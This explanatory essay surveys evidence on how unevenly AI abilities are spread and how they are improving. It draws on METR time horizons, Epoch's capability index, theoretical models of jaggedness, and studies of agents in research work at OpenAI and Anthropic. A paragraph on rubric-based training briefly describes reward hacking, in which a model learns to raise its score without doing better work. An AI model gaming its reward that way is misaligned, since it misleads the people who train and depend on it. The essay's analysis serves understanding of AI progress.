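METR published a major update on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks than before and more that have no single right answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly improving at the skills used in AI research, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's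 reporting, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months on METR's original plot, or grew eightfold in a year. The update found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

Models did worse on tasks that called for judgment, and Newsroom America describes two. In one, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the other, they designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These statements seem to conflict unless METR's bar is lower than real usefulness. Either way, models have improved at designing tests but are still worse at it than at coding.

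METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress sped up in 2024, but warned that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. The gap between these tasks and easily checked ones may be the most important unevenness of late 2026, and it is the hardest to measure because tests work best when someone can check the answer.

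### From 50% to 80% reliability

Most jobs require a worker to succeed more than half the time, so METR also calculates horizons for 80% reliability, which are much shorter. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours at 50% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says the horizon falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the standard rises from 50% to 80%. The article attributes both figures to GPT-6, but they appear to be METR's estimates for Opus 4.6.

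The size of the drop follows from METR's method, which assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, with each doubling of length cutting the odds by the same factor. A 50% success rate means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Going from 12 hours to 70 minutes takes about 3.4 halvings, so each halving multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. At that rate, 99% reliability would require tasks of about 19 seconds. That last figure should not be taken literally, because a few faulty tasks in the test would change it completely. But the shallow curve means that a task's length is a weak guide to whether the model will succeed. Even within software, Opus 4.6 failed some jobs that take a person an hour or two and finished others that take more than a working day.

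The time horizons are uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. She explains that the old test had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the trend more. When METR (2026) enlarged its test in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The rapid growth is well established, but the horizon for Opus 4.6, estimated at 12 hours, could easily be 6 or 25.

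### The simple tasks that models used to fail

Newer results also cover three of the simple failures that Bengio and colleagues listed: poor spatial reasoning, agents derailed by a basic error, and miscounted objects.

Language models have clearly become better at reasoning about space. On a trial version of Artificial Analysis's test of how well they can understand, plan and act in the physical world, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Fable 5.2 scored 75. The company is writing harder tasks because these models can already do most of the basic ones. However, both models still lost more than a fifth of the marks on a test meant to be easy, and a robot needs more than planned movements to do useful housework.

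Models must also have become better at recovering from errors, although the evidence is indirect. Suppose a job has 500 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish less than 1% of such jobs (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). To finish half of them, it would have to get 99.86% of steps right, or else notice its mistakes and repair them. Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours, so it must have rarely made mistakes or often repaired them. Developers have helped by giving agents better records. OpenAI added an experimental feature to Codex, its coding agent, that lets Astra keep notes during long sessions and search its earlier work. Older models worked from repeated summaries, which could leave out why a previous fix had failed.

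OpenAI's launch tables contain no test of counting objects in a photograph, so it is harder to tell whether models can now do this. The closest test is transcribing printed string quartets into digital notation, on which Astra scored 0.84 out of 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19. A model that miscounted the notes in a bar would presumably do badly on this test. But sheet music is much more orderly than a photograph of a crowded shelf, so models may still miscount objects in photographs.

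### Scores that rise together

The main evidence against jaggedness is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark in a set and compared the rankings in pairs. A correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for tests of different kinds.

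If the rankings agree this well, a single number for each model should capture most of what the tests reveal. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is such a number. The method behind it comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty:

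expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If s is 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%, and one four units above it 98%. If s is 2, a lead of two units is enough for 98%, so a modest gain in capability takes a model from failing the benchmark to nearly solving it.

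Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the known scores. Few models have been run on every benchmark, but any model with scores on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one links the two, so Epoch can compare models that have no benchmark in common. The index now combines 41 benchmarks.

On this approach, jaggedness is the difference between a model's actual score and the score that the formula predicts from a single number. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used an earlier set of 39 benchmarks, the predictions matched the actual scores very well. The same article includes a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation. The first sum accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The second accounted for much less.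 Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the article calls it "Claudiness". The remaining variation was consistent with noise.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a higher figure, with one factor explaining 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, because many of them seem to measure the same thing.

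Both results and the correlations are partly due to the data mixing old and new models. Among schoolchildren of all ages, height correlates with reading ability because older children are taller and better at reading. Similarly, a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model at nearly everything, and Epoch AI warns that this tends to make test results correlate when the models span a wide range of release dates. The correlations might be much weaker among models released in the same few months.

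Abilities can also improve together and remain uneven. Suppose three successive models beat 20%, 50% and 80% of adults at one task, and 5%, 10% and 15% of adults at another. Both tasks rank the models in the same order, yet the third model is excellent at the first task and poor at the second. The Epoch index can't detect this kind of unevenness because it estimates difficulty from AI systems' scores, not people's. If every model were bad at counting objects, the counting test would get a high D, and the predictions would still be accurate. The unexplained part therefore measures how models' strengths differ. It doesn't include weaknesses that all models share, which are what people usually mean by jaggedness.

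Even how models rank on such indexes depends on the choice of tests. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch index. In the Artificial Analysis index results that OpenAI published at Astra's launch, Fable 5.1 led by 65.7 to 61.2.

A general score is a reasonable first guess at how well a model will do on an untested task, which counts against the strongest version of Bengio's claim. But the guess is rough. The Epoch index rose from 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 166 for GPT-6 Astra, and nobody could have told from that rise alone that the Terminal-Bench Science score had nearly tripled while the LifeSciBench score had hardly changed.

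### Contamination, coverage and the human yardstick

Some high scores reflect memory as well as skill. If a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data, the test is contaminated and the score will be too high. OpenAI built its newer version of ExploitBench with more recent flaws because the older ones might have been in Astra's training data. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since the recent flaws may be harder to exploit. But contamination can make a model's abilities look uneven by raising its scores only in subjects whose tests have leaked.

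The choice of tests can also make AI look weaker. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. Designers also replace tests that models have mastered with harder ones, so the tests in use will always make AI look weak at something. Many kinds of work have no test at all. SemiAnalysis deliberately left government and real estate out of its 11 fields because it wanted only those where the best models would be most valuable. AGI Society found that nobody had yet measured Astra directly on several abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. High scores also don't guarantee good work. Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch's own tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index.

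People call AI jagged because they judge it by what people find hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks showed that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

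People would look just as uneven on a scale based on what is easy for machines. Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding the right passages in up to a million tokens (word fragments) of text, which would take a person days to read. A scale based on what is easy for people is still the natural one for deciding whether AI can do someone's job or get past defences built to stop human attackers. But a system could always be uneven on that scale because it isn't built like a person.

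## Why ability is uneven, and whether it will stay so

Bengio's warning assumes that AI will stay jagged. How safe that assumption is depends on why AI is jagged now.

### Gaps between known points

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains unevenness by gaps in what an AI system has learned. He imagines all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number that drifts up and down at random along the line, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant tasks may not. The system has the correct answers at scattered points and estimates the answers between them by drawing a straight line from each point to the next.

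The error is zero at the known points and largest midway between them. To get the expected squared error, Gans multiplies the distances to the known points on either side and divides by the length of the gap. Midway across a gap of length 1, that is 0.5 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.25, and midway across a gap of length 4, it is 2 × 2 / 4 = 1. Users can't see the known points, so two tasks that look alike to them may give very different results if only one is near a known point.

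Users also land in long gaps more often than they might expect. Gans compares the system to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long span, so the average span weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. This effect is called the inspection paradox, and it is stronger when the known points fall at random. If the average gap is then 1, a randomly chosen task lies in a gap of average length 2. Since the average error across a gap is a sixth of its length, a user who reasons from the average gap will expect an average error of 1/6, when it is actually 1/3. A benchmark can mislead in the same way if most of its questions come from areas that the training data covers well.

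Gans treats scaling, or using more data and computing power, as making the known points denser. Extra points never increase the error on any task, and doubling their number halves the average error. On the bridge, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the long one, and a randomly chosen task still lies in a gap twice the average length. Gans concludes that scaling improves reliability without changing how unevenly it is spread, which could explain why surprising failures continue while benchmark scores rise.

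This result is of limited use as a forecast, because Gans assumes that new points fall at random just as the old ones did, so the relative spread can't change. The gaps also shrink quickly in absolute terms. Suppose a system is useless in any gap longer than 2. With an average gap of 1, Gans's formulas put 41% of tasks in such gaps. Doubling the density of points cuts that to 9%, and doubling it again cuts it to 0.3%. If what matters is whether the system reaches a fixed standard, such as the performance of a skilled person, scaling eventually removes nearly all of the gaps where it falls short.

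Two changes to the spacing of the model's points matter more for Bengio's condition. If developers could space the same number of points evenly, the average error would fall from 1/3 to 1/6, the same drop as from doubling the number of random points. In practice, points probably cluster where data is plentiful, and Gans notes that this uneven density would leave some regions persistently hard even for a very large system.

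### What training rewards

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, build this kind of clustering into a model of training. Training changes a system's internal settings in many small steps, each intended to improve its score on some objective. In their model, the total amount of change is limited, and the objective determines how much of it goes to each ability. An ability that contributes little to the objective gets a small share and improves slowly.

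Suppose programming gets 80% of the budget and long-term planning gets 20%, and each ability improves in proportion to the amount it receives. A budget of 10 units then produces gains of 8 and 2, and a budget of 20 produces gains of 16 and 4, so the difference grows from 6 to 12. Scaling widens the difference here because nothing limits the gains, whereas in Gans's model it narrows absolute differences because error can't fall below zero. If the two abilities overlap, training one also improves the other, and the gap is smaller. Shu and Wei predict that larger models will stay uneven if the objective stays narrow, and that adding objectives for neglected abilities will revive them. Their paper is mainly theoretical, and they admit that the results depend on how researchers divide up and measure abilities.

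In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained a network on a game simple enough that we can know exactly what the network should learn. The game has two layers. Each board contains four records, and each record puts a weight into one of five slots. The first layer is adding up the weights in each slot. The second uses only the total in slot 1, which counts as low, neutral or high. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a neutral total leaves it alone. When the switch is on, the next board's slot 1 total has a 50% chance of being high and a 25% chance of being low. When it is off, those odds are reversed. The network sees the records but not the totals, and has to predict the odds for the next board.

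Tsiokos then checked whether a simple classifier could read the slot totals from the network's internal state. Its accuracy on new boards rose from 26–37% before training to 97–98% after for slot 1, but fell from 24–37% to 5–10% for the other four slots. In another version of the game, where every slot mattered, the classifier could read all five totals 88–95% of the time. Training had made the network's representation of the first layer uneven, strong only where the second layer needed it.

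The network was also uneven at the task it had trained on. Its average error was less than a thirtieth of the pass mark, but on some specially constructed sequences its probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points, as if it had the switch in the wrong position. In a later round, three networks misread a total of 473 boards, out of 24,435 possible boards for each network, and 433 of those errors were at or next to the totals where one category changes to another.

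Gaps in training data can't be the whole explanation, because Tsiokos changed the number of errors while keeping the data the same. Some networks had learned to compute the slot totals but didn't use them directly in their predictions. Connecting the totals to the predictions cut misreadings by a factor of between 1.3 and 17. Networks given the exact totals as separate on-off signals misread at most 2 boards, while those given them as plain numbers misread between 10 and 317. Further training could also destroy a skill. After a single update aimed only at prediction, networks that had computed the totals perfectly got at most 13 of 128 sample boards right.

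The networks were tiny, with about 40,000 adjustable settings, and Tsiokos trained only three for each condition, all on one family of tasks. Tsiokos examined 42 failing sequences, of which 19 remain unexplained, and leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. Even so, the experiment shows that a system can become very good at a task on average without reliably learning the simpler skills that underlie it.

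### Answers that a computer can check

Much of the unevenness in large language models probably comes from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule rewards the good attempts, and the training makes similar attempts more likely. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method is strongest for reasoning "when the reward can be checked". In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one, although it may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected format. A developer can run millions of these checks cheaply.

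Most work offers no such check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, notes that standard training with checkable rewards fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks because no program can check whether the result is correct. A business strategy, for example, may take years to prove right or wrong. This would explain why AI has improved faster at mathematics and code than at judgment, the pattern METR found in November.

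This explanation needs qualifying, because training in one subject can improve ability in another. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained one base model in several ways. Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers raised its score on a programming test by 24.4 points, even though the problems included almost no programming. Training on chat, without any reference answers, raised the same score by 23.8 points and improved mathematics nearly as much as the mathematics training did. But the quality of open-ended answers depended on the training method. Mathematics and code therefore seem to improve under a wider range of training than open-ended work does.

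Developers are already trying to train models on tasks that have no correct answer. One approach is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have another model judge each attempt against it. The danger is reward hacking, in which the model learns to score higher without doing better work. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by changing the criteria during training and having the judge compare pairs of attempts, which relies on good writing being easier to recognise than to produce. In creative writing, people preferred the trained model's work to the original model's 70.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. That is clear progress, but it doesn't show how the trained model compares with a good human writer.

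### Abilities that leave few traces

Some abilities may be missing from the training data altogether. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, point out that models learn mostly from what people have written or done, which rarely records the thinking behind it. A published proof, for example, usually leaves out the failed attempts and the moment when its author decided to try something else. They name six neglected abilities:

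- metacognition
- cognitive flexibility, or changing approach when the situation changes
- lifelong learning
- abductive reasoning, or finding a new explanation for what one observes
- social and common-sense reasoning
- emotional intelligence

Tests also neglect some abilities. Mineault and colleagues examined the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported when they launched their leading models in late 2025, and found only two that clearly required abilities in the least explored category, which includes cognitive flexibility and social reasoning. Developers improve what they measure, so a weakness that no test covers can persist unnoticed through several generations of models.

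In their main example, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of the time to build a web page with three chess puzzles in which the player can checkmate in one move. The models could write the code for a board with movable pieces, but they often filled it with impossible positions. In a longer session, Anthropic's coding agent kept repeating the same approach after being told it had failed, although it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. A novice programmer might struggle with the board but would probably notice that the puzzles didn't work. Mineault and colleagues expect newer models to fix this particular failure.

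They also looked for signs of self-correction in METR's time horizons. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its horizon at 80% reliability would be about 0.32 times its horizon at 50%. A lower ratio means the risk of failure falls as the work goes on, as it might for someone who notices mistakes and learns from them. The ratio has averaged about 0.2 since GPT-4, compared with 0.04 for people. Over the same period, the 50% horizon grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours. This suggests models can now do longer tasks mainly because they make fewer mistakes, and that they have not become much better at recovering from them. The ratio may have fallen recently, since METR's uncertain estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 put it at about 0.1.

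Mineault and colleagues propose training models on records of human thought, such as eye movements, spoken reasoning and brain activity. Nobody has collected enough of this data to test the idea properly, and the approach may be unnecessary. The researchers cited the ARC-AGI puzzles as evidence that models lack flexibility, but GPT-6 Astra has since nearly mastered the latest version when run on OpenAI's own software. They accept that ordinary AI research may remove the unevenness before neuroscience can help.

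### Two forecasts

One forecast is that the gaps will close as developers work on them. Past progress supports this, since research mathematics went from a weakness to a strength within months. In *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes how gaps close. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes for a single problem that holds back a whole system. AI companies concentrate on such problems, and solving one makes many uses possible at once. For example, models could already summarise a book well, but their slides were dull because they had to build them in code. Once Google's image generator could draw legible text, a model could produce each slide as a picture.

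There is also evidence of broad improvement. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to rate AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of leading models on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% to over 70%. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. If the trend continues, the success rate will reach 88–97% by 2030, which would leave little room for differences between tasks. But the study included only tasks where GPT-4 had estimated that AI would save time, so it left out many of the tasks AI is most likely to do badly. Across all the models tested, success rates still ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the written parts of installation and repair work.

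The other forecast is that AI will improve and stay uneven. Helen Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave several reasons besides the difficulty of checking answers in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. A programmer can paste a whole body of code into a model, but a university's grants manager relies on things that are harder to give it, such as outdated guidance, awkward websites and knowing whom to phone. Some work involves opponents who are trying to make the system fail. Other work is partly physical, even when it looks like desk work. These obstacles come from the tasks and would remain if models became more intelligent, although developers could reduce them. Toner doesn't expect progress to be slow or harmless, and thinks AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things.

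Mollick also expects jaggedness to last, partly because models don't permanently learn from new experience. He describes a project in which an AI system reproduced and updated 12 medical reviews in two days, work that would normally take about 12 person-years. The system couldn't email researchers to ask for unpublished data. This limitation caused less than 1% of the errors, but it meant a person still had to be involved.

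In both forecasts, most present weaknesses disappear. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) therefore recommends testing each new model on whatever the last one couldn't do. The forecasts differ on whether other weaknesses will remain or appear. Toner reports one argument that they won't, because once AI can do AI research, it can fix whatever it is still bad at. This could happen, but research requires judgment about which ideas are good, and judgment is among the hardest abilities to train. An AI researcher that lacked it might keep improving at mathematics and code while making little progress on its worst weaknesses.

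AI abilities will probably stay uneven for the next few years, because the main causes are still present and the methods for dealing with them are new. The case that they will always be uneven is much weaker, because nearly all of these causes depend on what developers choose to train and measure.

### What would tell them apart

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this unevenness. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average, capped at 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these scores across tasks. A model has an index of 0 if its score relative to humans is the same on every task, whether that score is high or low.

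Morris and colleagues illustrate the index with two tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, so the index fell to 0.91. Two tasks are too few to establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to persist.

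Comparing models with people matters because raw scores can spread out for reasons other than uneven ability. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) counted how many distinct, coherent ideas models could produce for each of 155 science questions. The stronger models' counts varied more from question to question. But the count has no upper limit, so a model that produces more ideas has more room to vary. The models tested are also now old.

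The index alone doesn't show whether Bengio's condition holds. A model that scores 1 on one task and −1 on another has an index of 1, and so does a model that scores 3 and 1, but only the first is worse than most people at something. Mollick reports a forecast by the writer Tomas Pueyo that AI will end up like the second model, still uneven but better than people even at its weakest tasks. Such an AI would count as AGI under most definitions, and it would no longer fit Bengio's picture of a system that is dangerous but weak elsewhere.

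The most informative figure is therefore a model's lowest score relative to people across a wide range of tasks, including some without checkable answers. If that score rises towards the human average over several generations of models, the gaps are closing. If it stays low while the best scores climb, the second forecast is right. Testers would need to write some of the tasks after each model's release, because developers tend to fix the weaknesses that published tests reveal. If a model improves only on the published tests, its developers have fixed the known gaps, and users will keep finding others.

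## Studies of AI in real work

In New Delhi, Bengio also said that a business deploying AI needs to know whether it will be good at the intended job. Benchmarks are only indirect evidence of this, because their designers choose the tasks and mistakes have no real consequences. Studies of people using AI at work are fewer and messier, but their evidence is more direct.

### The consultants' experiment

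The best-known study is the 2023 experiment that gave the "jagged frontier" its name. Researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at the firm BCG to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts (summarized in *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026).

Some consultants had to devise a product and plan its launch, an 18-part job that suited GPT-4. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the work, worked 25.1% faster, and produced results of 40% higher quality. Others had to solve a business case by combining a spreadsheet with interviews, a task the researchers had designed to be hard for the AI. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

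Most consultants could evidently solve the case by themselves, but using GPT-4 led some of them to wrong answers. The error rate was 15.5% without GPT-4, and 29.4% and 40.0% in the two groups that used it. The researchers chose the case because it was difficult for AI, so the result is evidence of how much harm misplaced trust can do, but not of how often consultants meet such cases.

Developers have replaced GPT-4 several times since, and a current model might well solve that case. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models and published the results, so its figures describe an outdated model. The underlying difficulty may remain if errors are still as unevenly spread as Gans's model predicts.

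### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often coding agents finish the work that the company's researchers give them.

OpenAI described its method in a September report that has the same main title as its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier examines records of researchers' sessions with agents and judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long they would probably take a person and leaves out those with uncertain outcomes. It updated the method for the November report, which gives the share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention.

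According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks by themselves in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. In the September report, over half of the successes on these longer tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

The kind of work made an even larger difference. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model for its users). A manager who knew only that models are good programmers might have expected the opposite. The 54-point gap may partly reflect differences in task length rather than skill, but it would still be useful to anyone deciding what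 to delegate.

These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so none is a success rate for AI research as a whole. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If 26% of delegated tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 10% = 23%. If researchers learn what agents do well and delegate more routine work, raising its share to 72%, the rate becomes 46%, although the agents haven't improved. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate could account for part of the rise.

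OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks than before, which could bias the figures in the other direction by hiding some of the agents' improvement. Tasks that nobody delegates don't appear in the figures. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output when OpenAI sorted it using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks. To find out how much research agents can do, OpenAI would have to give them a random sample of its researchers' work, including the tasks that researchers prefer to do themselves.

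Naam (2026) uses the same data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. At 80% reliability, the time horizon Naam derives from benchmark scores is 33 times the one OpenAI's records imply for comparable models. Some gap is to be expected, since benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers.

But a factor of 33 probably overstates the difference. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist, whereas benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks. If more than one in five delegated tasks were impossible, even a very capable agent couldn't reach 80% success, and its measured horizon would be zero. Even a modest share would shrink the horizon considerably. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum.

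OpenAI's researchers value the agents despite the failures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that an agent can be very useful even if it fails at more than half of its longer jobs, provided that someone can spot the failures with little effort.

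Interviewees still complained about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the report sampled, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra about pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

OpenAI's success rates don't show whether all this help produces better models sooner. METR examined that question in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

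Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR's evaluators in. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

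METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
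| Central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models don't fit that pattern.

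METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. This attribution is much harder to check than the speed-up itself, because Anthropic's progress can't be compared with what it would have been without AI, and because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

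Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), which discusses a redacted document, reports that the company's private central estimate was only just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators behind it. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to 2.

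Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. As The Rundown AI points out, some of the ratings behind this figure came from Claude itself.

### Fast engineering and weak judgment

Agents look weaker when the research is open-ended. Many evaluations have found that they can make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but those tasks are narrow. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies of open-ended work. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected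 both results. Two papers are a small sample, but the findings fit what OpenAI's interviewees said about judgment.

AI can speed up research without being good at invention, because people can supply the ideas. Suppose a project takes 30 hours of choosing and judging ideas and 70 hours of engineering. If agents make only the engineering ten times faster, the project takes 37 hours instead of 100, so research goes 2.7 times as fast. Even if the engineering took no time, research would go only 3.3 times as fast, because the other 30 hours would remain. OpenAI similarly predicted in September that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

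This account runs into trouble if agents are speeding researchers up by much more than threefold, which is what Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, believes. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment. The calculation starts from the estimate that models are improving twice as fast:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If compute isn't growing any faster, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
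2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour would then have to be four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. By now it might be about tenfold.

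Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, close to this figure, although people can easily misjudge their own productivity. In the 100-hour project, a tenfold speed-up would be impossible if choosing and judging ideas still took more than 10 hours. So if Cotra is right, either agents already help a lot with those decisions or the decisions never took much of researchers' time. If agents are as weak at judgment as the two case studies suggest, and judgment takes up much of the work, one of Cotra's assumptions must be wrong. METR probably redacted the evidence that might settle this.

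### One ability that could raise the others

Skill at AI research is only one ability, but it is unusual because it can produce better AI. A system that writes poor contracts and miscounts objects might still help build a successor that does both well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that accelerating AI progress poses new dangers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules.

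This strengthens Bengio's case against waiting for an AGI moment. An uneven system could speed up progress in every field, including dangerous ones, long before any system matched people at nearly everything. Measuring AI's skill at AI research would be a better way to watch for this speedup than asking how close AI is to AGI.

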